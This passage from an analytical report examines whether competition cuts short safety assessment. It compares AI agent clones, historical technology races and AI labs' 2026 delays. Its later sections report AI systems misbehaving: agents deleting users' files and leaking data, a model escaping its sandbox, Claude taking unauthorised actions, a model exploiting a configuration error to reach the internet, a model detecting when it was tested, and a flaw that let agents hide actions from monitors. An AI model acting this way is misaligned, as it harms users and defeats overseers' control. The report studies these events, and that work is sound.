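The reports of harm are mostly anecdotes, and only one clearly involves one of the copies. In that case, a consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that he had asked QClaw to sort his files into two folders and that it permanently erased dozens of documents, including client reports. Other Chinese users said that their agents had given company finances or personal information to strangers, or had run up large bills in the background. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* mentions a Meta AI security employee who couldn't stop OpenClaw from deleting many emails, and malware that steals the agent's stored keys.

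There are figures for exposure but not for losses. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic analysis of AI agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet, of which more than 15,000 were vulnerable to known methods of taking control. In mid-March the company SecurityScorecard counted only 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States. The counts may differ because the number of installations grew or because the counting methods differed. Neither set of figures shows how many installations were broken into.

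A longer assessment might well have saved the consultant's files. CNCERT named accidental deletion as a hazard on 10 March, and a tester could have checked for it by having QClaw sort folders of dummy documents. Tencent could also have made the agent move files to the recycle bin instead of erasing them, which would have helped even if testing had missed the fault. Scanning add-ons before users can install them is also quick, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommended that platforms do it.

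The test for premature release is harder to apply to flaws in OpenClaw's own code. Researchers reported another 247 between the start of March and 15 April, or about 38 a week. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 advisories by 15 May, which implies about 30 a week over the following month. Another week was almost certain to reveal new flaws, which favours waiting, but the same was true every week for at least two months. Researchers were finding so many flaws partly because OpenClaw was popular, so a company testing its own copy in private would probably have found fewer. For such a company, passing on fixes quickly mattered more than finding every flaw itself.

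Delaying the copies would also have left people with the original, which anyone could download. Gordon reports that engineers were charging 500 yuan ($72) to install it in people's homes and offices. Someone who would have paid for that was probably better off with a well-isolated cloud version. But one-click installation also brought in people who would never have managed to install the original and would otherwise have had no agent. They included the students and retirees among the nearly 1,000 people who queued outside Tencent's headquarters for help. Whether the copies reduced harm depends on how many of their users came from each group, which nobody seems to have counted.

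### Comparing the cases

| | Search chatbots | AI browsers | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between launches | 69 days to Bing chat, 111 to Bard's opening | 104 days | About three months to the first copies, but 39 days from its renaming to the March rush |
| Did the rivals copy? | They responded to the demand but already had the technology | Probably not | Yes |
| Who knew the main hazard? | Staff, and researchers in general | The public | The public |
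| Recorded harm | Embarrassment, lost market value | Demonstrations only | Lost files and leaked data, total unknown |
| Would longer assessment have helped? | Yes for Bing chat's long conversations, no for falsehoods | A little | Yes for deletion and add-ons, partly for flaws in the code |

In every case, someone had identified the main hazard before the rival launched. This counts against the simplest version of the fourth link, in which a shorter test means nobody finds the fault in time. Extra weeks would have helped mainly by giving the companies time to act on what they or others already knew. Some useful measures, such as limiting conversation length or making deletion reversible, would have taken days. A company determined to launch could have spent months on assessment and still skipped these measures.

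The evidence that rivalry caused these quick launches is stronger in some cases than in others. Google's staff described pressure to catch up, and the companies that copied OpenClaw launched within days of one another. But OpenAI launched Atlas later than it had reportedly planned, which is evidence against a hurried response to Comet.

These cases are on record because something went wrong, so they can't show how often fast copying does harm. Suppose rivals copied 100 products quickly and 100 slowly, and five in each group failed badly. Someone who collected only the quick failures would have five alarming stories, though speed had made no difference. Researchers and journalists also look hardest at products that many people use, which further biases the sample. A fair comparison would have to include quick copies that caused no scandal, such as the research tool that OpenAI launched 53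 days after Google's, and slow copies that failed.

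## Historical cases of technologies that spread under competition

Rivals copied chatbots, AI browsers and OpenClaw so recently that much of the harm may not have appeared yet. The harm from older technologies has had decades to appear, which is one reason people use those technologies as warnings about AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that companies racing to deploy AI will cut corners on safety, citing three disasters. Ford developed the Pinto in 25 months to compete with imported cars, and its fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried to match Airbus with the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people after the company had cut spending on maintenance and training.

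Competition played different roles in these examples. Boeing was responding to a particular rival's product, whereas the Bhopal plant was already operating and nobody there was rushing to release anything. Bhopal may show that competition reduces safety spending, but it isn't evidence about whether rivals copy a new capability too soon.

A disaster can show that something is possible, which may be enough for an overview for general readers. Finding out whether and how competition caused the damage requires checking each of the four links separately.

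### The 1955 polio vaccine

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a large trial, and the US government licensed it the same day. According to the US National Archives' educational site DocsTeach, reports of polio linked to the vaccine were circulating by 25 April. Investigators traced most of the defective doses to Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved makers, which recalled its vaccine on 27 April. The live virus in those doses paralysed about 164 people and killed 10. Counts of all the polio cases vary. Time reported a government count of 169 in 1955, more than half of them in people infected by a vaccinated child. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases to Cutter's vaccine.

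Salk's method used formaldehyde to kill the virus. In Cutter's vaccine, clumps of protein had kept the formaldehyde from reaching some of the virus, as Roos explains in an article for History.com. The government had finished its own tests for live virus on only about half of all the makers' lots before releasing them, and released most lots after reading the makers' records. The Public Health Service later criticised its own safety tests as well as Cutter's vaccine. There had been a warning in 1954, when monkeys became paralysed after Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, injected them with Cutter's vaccine, as Paul Offit recounts in his 2005 history of the incident.

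Rivalry between the polio vaccine makers probably didn't determine how quickly the vaccine was rolled out. A charity had ordered vaccine from them before the trial results were out, so they had a buyer whoever finished first. Parents wanted their children protected before summer, when polio was at its worst, and the health secretary told a Senate committee that nobody could have foreseen the demand. Canada faced the same demand, but its government took over production and distribution, and no such disaster happened there. Canada also tested its vaccine more thoroughly, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from having a single public supplier and how much from better tests.

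The release was still premature when judged by its harms and benefits. Polio peaks in late summer, so spending a few weeks in April testing every lot would have deprived few children of protection. Skipping the tests didn't save that time anyway, because the surgeon general halted all vaccinations on 8 May.

In 1935, competing teams led by Maurice Brodie in New York and John Kolmer in Philadelphia gave two different polio vaccines to a total of about 21,000 people. Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Polio Vaccine* reports that by December a government doctor had counted twelve cases of polio after these vaccinations, six of them fatal. Use of both vaccines stopped, and most virologists came to believe that no vaccine could work against polio. The teams' haste may therefore have delayed the development of an effective vaccine.

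### American nuclear reactors in the 1960s

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a nuclear power station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money. J. Samuel Walker's history for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a bidding war in which General Electric wanted to beat Westinghouse and to convince electricity companies that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse responded with fixed prices of its own. The two firms sold twelve more plants this way in three years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

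Orders sped up after the firms withdrew these offers in June 1966. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) counts 44 more orders in the next year and a half, even though buyers now had to bear any cost overruns. The buyers had seen a low price but no large plant in operation. By the time the first full-scale plants of the two main types were running, electricity companies had ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity, about 136 times the capacity of Oyster Creek.

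The reactor manufacturers were clearly rivals, but most of their customers had local monopolies and weren't racing one another, so the rush of orders looks more like herding than competition. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, ordered two huge reactors in a region with cheap coal, many analysts took it as proof that nuclear power was a mature technology, even though the Authority had no more experience with large reactors than anyone else.

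Electricity demand was also growing by about 7% a year, and the government wanted nuclear power to succeed. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER 2026), a free-market think tank, puts much of the blame on government. It argues that subsidies encouraged companies to build plants that were too large and too varied, and that a 1957 law capping accident payouts was instrumental in creating the industry. Gillespie and colleagues support the point about the law, reporting that both manufacturers had told Congress they wouldn't sell commercial reactors without liability protection.

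Nuclear plant designs grew from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts while nobody had run a plant much larger than 200. Engineers scaled up from smaller plants, as they had done successfully with coal. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, finds that official reviews for construction permits were already getting longer in the late 1960s, during the rush. They averaged 14 months for permits issued before a 1971 court ruling on environmental assessment, and 33 months for applications filed after it. Longer reviews still couldn't make up for the lack of experience operating large plants.

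Benson also provides rare evidence on the fourth link. Reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 1% longer later reported about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents. If that relationship holds over a wider range, doubling the review time would correspond to about a quarter fewer incidents. Benson warns that the data can't establish that longer reviews caused the difference, and minor incidents may be a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown.

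The clearest harm was financial. Plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones. Gillespie and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the delay that raised these costs came from inexperienced buyers, larger designs or new safety rules.

A rush can also commit an industry to the wrong design. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argues that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling, came to dominate largely because of early adoption and heavy development, although experts considered other designs better. But Gillespie and colleagues report that the alternatives ran late or broke down when the government tried them in demonstration plants, which is a reason to doubt Cowan's argument.

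### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines ordered hundreds of Airbus jets after years of buying only from Boeing. Within six weeks, Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an updated 737 with new engines, which it could deliver years sooner than a new design. Competition from the A320neo changed what Boeing built and how soon.

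The 737 sits closer to the ground than the A320, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down, but the software relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people. The A320neo had no such fault. A copied feature can be more dangerous than the original because the company copying it has to fit it to a different product.

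The evidence of commercial pressure is also strong. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) summarises a congressional finding that competition with Airbus led Boeing to work extensively to cut costs and stay on schedule. Boeing managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*. Managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

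Boeing had plenty of time to test the 737 MAX. More than five years passed between the launch decision and certification in March 2017, and test aircraft flew for over a year. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds.

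Rivalry seems to have caused harm by influencing the aircraft's design and what Boeing disclosed. Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted an aircraft their pilots could switch to without expensive training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed time in a simulator. Drawing attention to MCAS would have put that selling point at risk, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing didn't act on what it found in 2012, so another year of testing would have made little difference.

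The case for delay was stronger after the first 737 MAX crash. Good Morning America reported that the FAA had estimated the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if Boeing didn't change MCAS, an average of about one every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came within five months of the first.

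### Bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the late 1980s some American cancer specialists began giving women with breast cancer doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy their bone marrow. They then restored the marrow with cells collected from the patient beforehand. Early results looked impressive, but the studies compared these women with past patients. This made the new treatment seem more effective than it was, because doctors had chosen women who were fit enough to survive it.

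More than 30,000 women with breast cancer had high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants before randomised trials showed that the treatment didn't help them live longer. *False Hope* (2007), by Richard Rettig and colleagues, describes how transplants were profitable and university hospitals competed for patients with one another and with a commercial chain. The book also describes doctors who sincerely believed in the treatment, enthusiastic press coverage and patients with few other hopes. Courts had a large influence too. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to pay for a transplant, which gave other insurers a strong reason to pay.

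The spread of the treatment delayed its assessment. Few women would join a trial that might assign them to ordinary chemotherapy when they could get a transplant elsewhere. A trial led from Philadelphia took from 1990 to 1997 to enrol 553 women. At about 3,000 transplants a year, doctors would have treated that many patients in roughly two months, though not all transplant patients had the advanced cancer that this trial studied. Three years after treatment, 32% of the women in the transplant group were alive, compared with 38% of those on ordinary chemotherapy, a difference that could be due to chance.

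The fourth link is strong in this case, because a finished trial would have spared thousands of women a harsher treatment that killed some of them. The evidence that competition was responsible is weaker, because hospitals without competitors would have faced the same hopeful patients and lawsuits.

The four links leave out the danger of delaying the trials. In those links, assessment comes before release, so haste can only cut the assessment short. Here the release made later assessment harder, because people who might have served as a comparison group had already received the technology.

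### The Comet and the Boeing 707

The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, and in April another broke up near Naples. Government engineers at Farnborough put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal cracked because repeated stretching had weakened it, a process engineers call fatigue.

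Boeing's 707 entered service in October 1958, more than six years after de Havilland's Comet. It had a thicker skin and reinforcing straps to stop cracks from spreading. De Havilland had shared what it learned, and Boeing went on to sell many times as many jets as de Havilland did, which economists would call a second-mover advantage.

Boeing approved the 707's prototype in April 1952, before the Comet had carried a paying passenger, and it already had experience building jet bombers. Even so, a large jet airliner took years to develop. Because copying was slow, the 707 benefited from the Comet's crashes without any company having to choose to wait.

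The delay also had to be long, because a follower can learn from the leader only if the fault appears before the follower launches. The Elba crash came 20 months after the Comet entered service, and a public inquiry heard that metal fatigue was the explanation in October 1954, after 29 months of service. AI developers often launch within a year of a rival's demonstration. A jet maker that had followed the Comet that quickly would have learned nothing about fatigue from it. By contrast, the worst behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot appeared within days.

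De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue. Its test cabin survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles, while the Comet that crashed near Elba had made about 1,300 flights. But engineers had already used the same cabin to check its strength at roughly twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to later cracks. The results were therefore misleading, and running the test for longer wouldn't have corrected them. The engineers needed to test a second cabin that hadn't been overstretched. De Havilland hoped to beat the Americans to market, but a company with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

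### The pause in recombinant-DNA research

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined DNA from different sources and copied it in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous.

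Berg later wrote that every laboratory had observed the pause, although they were competing hard for discoveries. This is good evidence that rivalry doesn't always shorten assessment, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The pause lasted only seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and had been proposed by some of the strongest competitors. A scientist who broke it couldn't have claimed credit without publishing evidence of the breach, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

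The later safety rules came under more strain. By 1977 several teams were racing to make bacteria produce insulin, which promised fame and money. Stephen Hall describes the contest in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). A team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health hadn't yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work to a high-security laboratory in England because of the American restrictions. Genentech, a young company, won the race by building the insulin genes chemically, a method that the rules hardly restricted.

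Genentech's success shows that rules can change which method wins without slowing the race much. It also gave the public a useful drug. The San Francisco breach is some evidence for the third link, though the breach did no known harm.

None of the accidents that scientists feared in 1974 has happened. The precautions may have prevented them, but the danger was probably small, because no disaster followed even after American regulators began relaxing the rules within a few years. The pause may still have been sensible, since nobody knew in 1974 how large the danger was and waiting seven months did little harm.

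### The atomic bomb

Physicists who had fled Europe urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left it on grounds of conscience.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany dropped out of the race, which suggests that pre-emption was not its only motive. By 1944 the project had a huge workforce, the war against Japan was still going on, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Fear of a rival can start a programme that other motives then keep going. It can also start one by mistake, as it did here, since Germany had made little progress towards a bomb.

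The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union had run a small bomb project since 1943, and Stalin made it a top priority within weeks of Hiroshima. The demonstration and the rivalry both clearly mattered, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own bomb until August 1949, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied details of the American plutonium design and Soviet scientists copied it closely. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved them only a year or two. They still had to find uranium and build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium. A stolen design doesn't allow quick copying if the copier also needs scarce materials. The comparison fits AI models that rivals must train with thousands of scarce chips much better than models whose weights they can download.

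The Soviet Union's haste to produce plutonium did serious harm. Its plant at Mayak, in the Urals, exposed workers to large doses of radiation, and from 1949 it dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, from which villagers drew their water. Safer storage would have put the plant behind schedule. Secrecy and an unaccountable government, as well as rivalry with the United States, made this possible.

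In 1942, some physicists on the American atomic bomb project examined the most extreme hazard they could think of, that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it couldn't. A race creates less pressure to skip a check like this, because a few theorists can do it while everyone else keeps working.

### The cases against the four links

| Case | Did a demonstration prompt copying? | Did rivalry speed it up? | Did rivalry shorten assessment? | Would more assessment have prevented harm? |
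|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | No, six makers produced one scientist's vaccine | Probably less than public demand did | Probably not, since the government set the tests | Yes, if it had tested every lot |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes, though the demonstration was a price | Yes among makers, while buyers followed one another | Not official reviews, but orders outran experience | Perhaps |
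| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | It weakened assessment more than it shortened it | Only if Boeing had acted on the results |
| Bone-marrow transplants | Yes | Partly | Partly, as wide use slowed the trials | Yes |
| Comet and 707 | Partly | No clear sign | No clear sign | A different test would have, for the Comet |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes, in the later insulin race | Not during the pause, though one team later broke a rule | No known harm |
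| Atomic bomb | Yes, in the Soviet Union | Yes | Probably, in the Soviet Union | Yes, at Mayak |

The Soviet bomb comes closest to fitting all four links, though it is the case least like a commercial product. The 737 MAX, the case most often cited as a warning, fits the first two links well and the last two only loosely.

Counting the rows would not show how often each link holds, because people remember these cases, like the three AI products, for something terrible that happened or something admirable that scientists did. Dozens of companies rushed out pocket calculators in the early 1970s and prices collapsed within a few years, but people rarely cite the calculator in arguments about AI. Disasters are also better documented. The House committee spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX, but Congress had no reason to investigate how Airbus had tested the A320neo.

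Even a fair sample of disasters would be weak evidence, because most products have competitors. Suppose that 90% of new products face competition and that competition has no effect on safety. Then about 90% of disasters will involve competition anyway, and the chance that three disasters picked at random all do is 73%. If competition instead doubles the risk of disaster, it will be present in about 95% of disasters, and the chance rises to 85%. Someone who began by thinking that the two possibilities were equally likely should move only from 50% to 54% after seeing all three. (The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever competition is very common.)

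A memo in which a manager cancels a test to beat a rival would be much stronger evidence that competition caused a failure than the existence of the rival. So would a comparison with other suppliers who were in the same hurry. All six polio vaccine makers were licensed on the same day and faced the same impatient public. Langmuir, Nathanson and Diamond (1955), in *An Estimate of The Extent of the National Problem of Poliomyelitis*, linked Cutter's vaccine to the disease but judged the cases that followed other makers' vaccines to be coincidental. If that early judgement was right, the other five makers worked under the same pressure without causing a detectable outbreak, and something particular to Cutter must be part of the explanation.

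Selection bias also affects cases of restraint. Scientists still celebrate Asilomar, but a call for a pause that everyone ignored would leave little trace. Hindsight also distorts the record, because after a crash investigators can find the one simulator session that predicted it among thousands of other results that may have looked just as worrying but were not followed by a crash.

Avoiding these problems requires choosing the technologies before knowing how they turned out. A study that followed 21 new technologies through German hospitals came closer to this than work that starts from a famous disaster. A similar study for this question would list the new products of a given period, record how soon rivals copied each one, and only then look up the harm each caused, but none appears to exist.

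## Attempts by companies and governments to delay release

During 2026 the leading AI companies withheld finished models from the public, stopped training runs and asked for rules that would make their rivals wait too. These episodes are a more direct test than any past disaster of whether a delay can last while companies compete. But most of the facts come from the companies, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had gone ahead.

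### A head start for defenders

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was good at finding flaws in code and turning them into attacks. It gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Under a plan called Project Glasswing, the partners would repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. In Commey's example, withholding a model delayed access for defenders as well as attackers. A restricted release can avoid this by giving defenders access first.

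Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, meaning ones rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and repairs there went much more slowly:

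| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to prove real and serious, so maintainers had patched about 2% of the likely total after six weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, apparently because it includes less serious ones. Both counts are early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some patch without announcing it. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and Anthropic usually allows users about 45 more days to install the patch, so even a flaw reported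 on the first day needs about two months.

Defenders may not have had much longer than that. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical history of Anthropic's warnings, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in a post that it had held Mythos back from February to June. If so, the first partners had between eight and twelve weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, and these had four weeks at most. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards before any general release, which could have prolonged the defenders' advantage. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

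Rivals took longer to catch up than their launch dates suggest. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly four months of progress behind at exploiting flaws when it came out later in April. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) reported that by early August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or exceed Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5, on general benchmarks, which are a poor guide to skill at attacking networks.

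Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Defenders outside the programme also had to do without it, though they had substitutes. Companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for not releasing the details that would let others check. His objection is weaker when applied to exploiting flaws, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. The case for withholding Mythos therefore depends mainly on its ability to exploit flaws.

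OpenAI restricted both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what it would do for most people. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, access began on 3 September with selected organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users within days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Most customers lose little from these refusals, so *B*, the benefit lost by waiting, stays small. The restriction doesn't help with hazards testers can't measure. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

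Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted initial access to it, 9to5Google reported. The restriction did little to slow the rest of the series. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Pausing training

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was running it. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI's new monitoring will also permanently take up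 computing power, which the company estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work.

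In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. But both companies had just had security failures, which are at least as likely to have been the cause.

OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Two days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour later, according to Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*. Whatever the reason for the timing, OpenAI kept releasing other models despite the pause in training.

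The pause lasted 11 days, and this time there is some evidence of what a company can find during a delay. OpenAI tasked teams of AI agents with breaking out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, according to the company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, so the search also helped people with no connection to OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) points out that they hadn't verified the repairs.

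On 28 September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI was shelving the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This probably cost OpenAI more than a short training pause would have, since it had already paid to build the model, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

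On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and longest stage of building it, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models. The company had still announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

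Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, but the rise isn't a clean measure of their opinion, because Anthropic was joining a set of global share indexes at the close and funds that track them had to buy.

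Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot audit the delay, because they never saw the original November date and will not see training start. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its share sale. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something.

In the same announcement, Anthropic described an experiment: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. This gives people time to study the model before it helps build its successor. How much this delays progress depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it made research 20% faster than the old one (an invented figure), two weeks without it would set progress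 back by a little over two days. If it did all the research by itself, the setback would be the full two weeks.

### Asking rivals to slow down too

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to AI development, with little success, according to Dawn. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a more targeted scheme, in which a model's failure in tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger a pause. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches.

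Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, laboratories in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek wider agreements that include China. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's later six-week delay was about a tenth of the shorter period.

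The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has fully kept this promise, because giving evaluators the same access as employees would expose trade secrets. Days before the essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff that some laboratories might not agree to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

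Competition law is an obstacle to an agreement on speed, because companies that jointly hold back a product leave their customers without a substitute. Amodei wanted government support for legally difficult kinds of coordination. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. As an example, he said OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a step is safe, before training runs likely to make a model much more capable. A company can do that on its own, though a shared speed limit would need legal cover.

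President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. However, on 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It does not limit how early a company can launch.

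Many people also suspected Amodei's motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted that the company's June call for a slowdown came days after it reportedly filed for the sale. A DeepSeek engineer rejected the September proposal because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A leading company can benefit from a rule that preserves its lead, but that doesn't make its warnings false. Even so, a rival that thinks the proposal is a trick has no reason to join.

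UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？* cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 new models from ten leading Chinese companies in the month of the essay. NDTV counts at least 10 to 12 from the main American laboratories in the same month. Nikkei included image and voice models but left out products built on another company's model, while NDTV included variants and updates, so the counts don't show which country released more.

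The testing site BenchLM allows a more consistent comparison, but only of language models. Eight Chinese companies released 2 models in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. American companies released 59 over the nine months. The Chinese pace in the third quarter, 6.7 a month, was about the same as the American average for all nine months. These figures show that Chinese releases were speeding up, but not how companies responded to the essay. Models released in September had been in development for months, and many of the Chinese ones were small, cheap versions that didn't advance the frontier.

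### Making everyone wait

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gives the US government up to 30 days to examine the most powerful models before release, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. That is about 21 working days, close to the European yardstick of 20. The models are tested for cyber capabilities, but developers submit them voluntarily, so a company that fears losing a month to a rival can decline.

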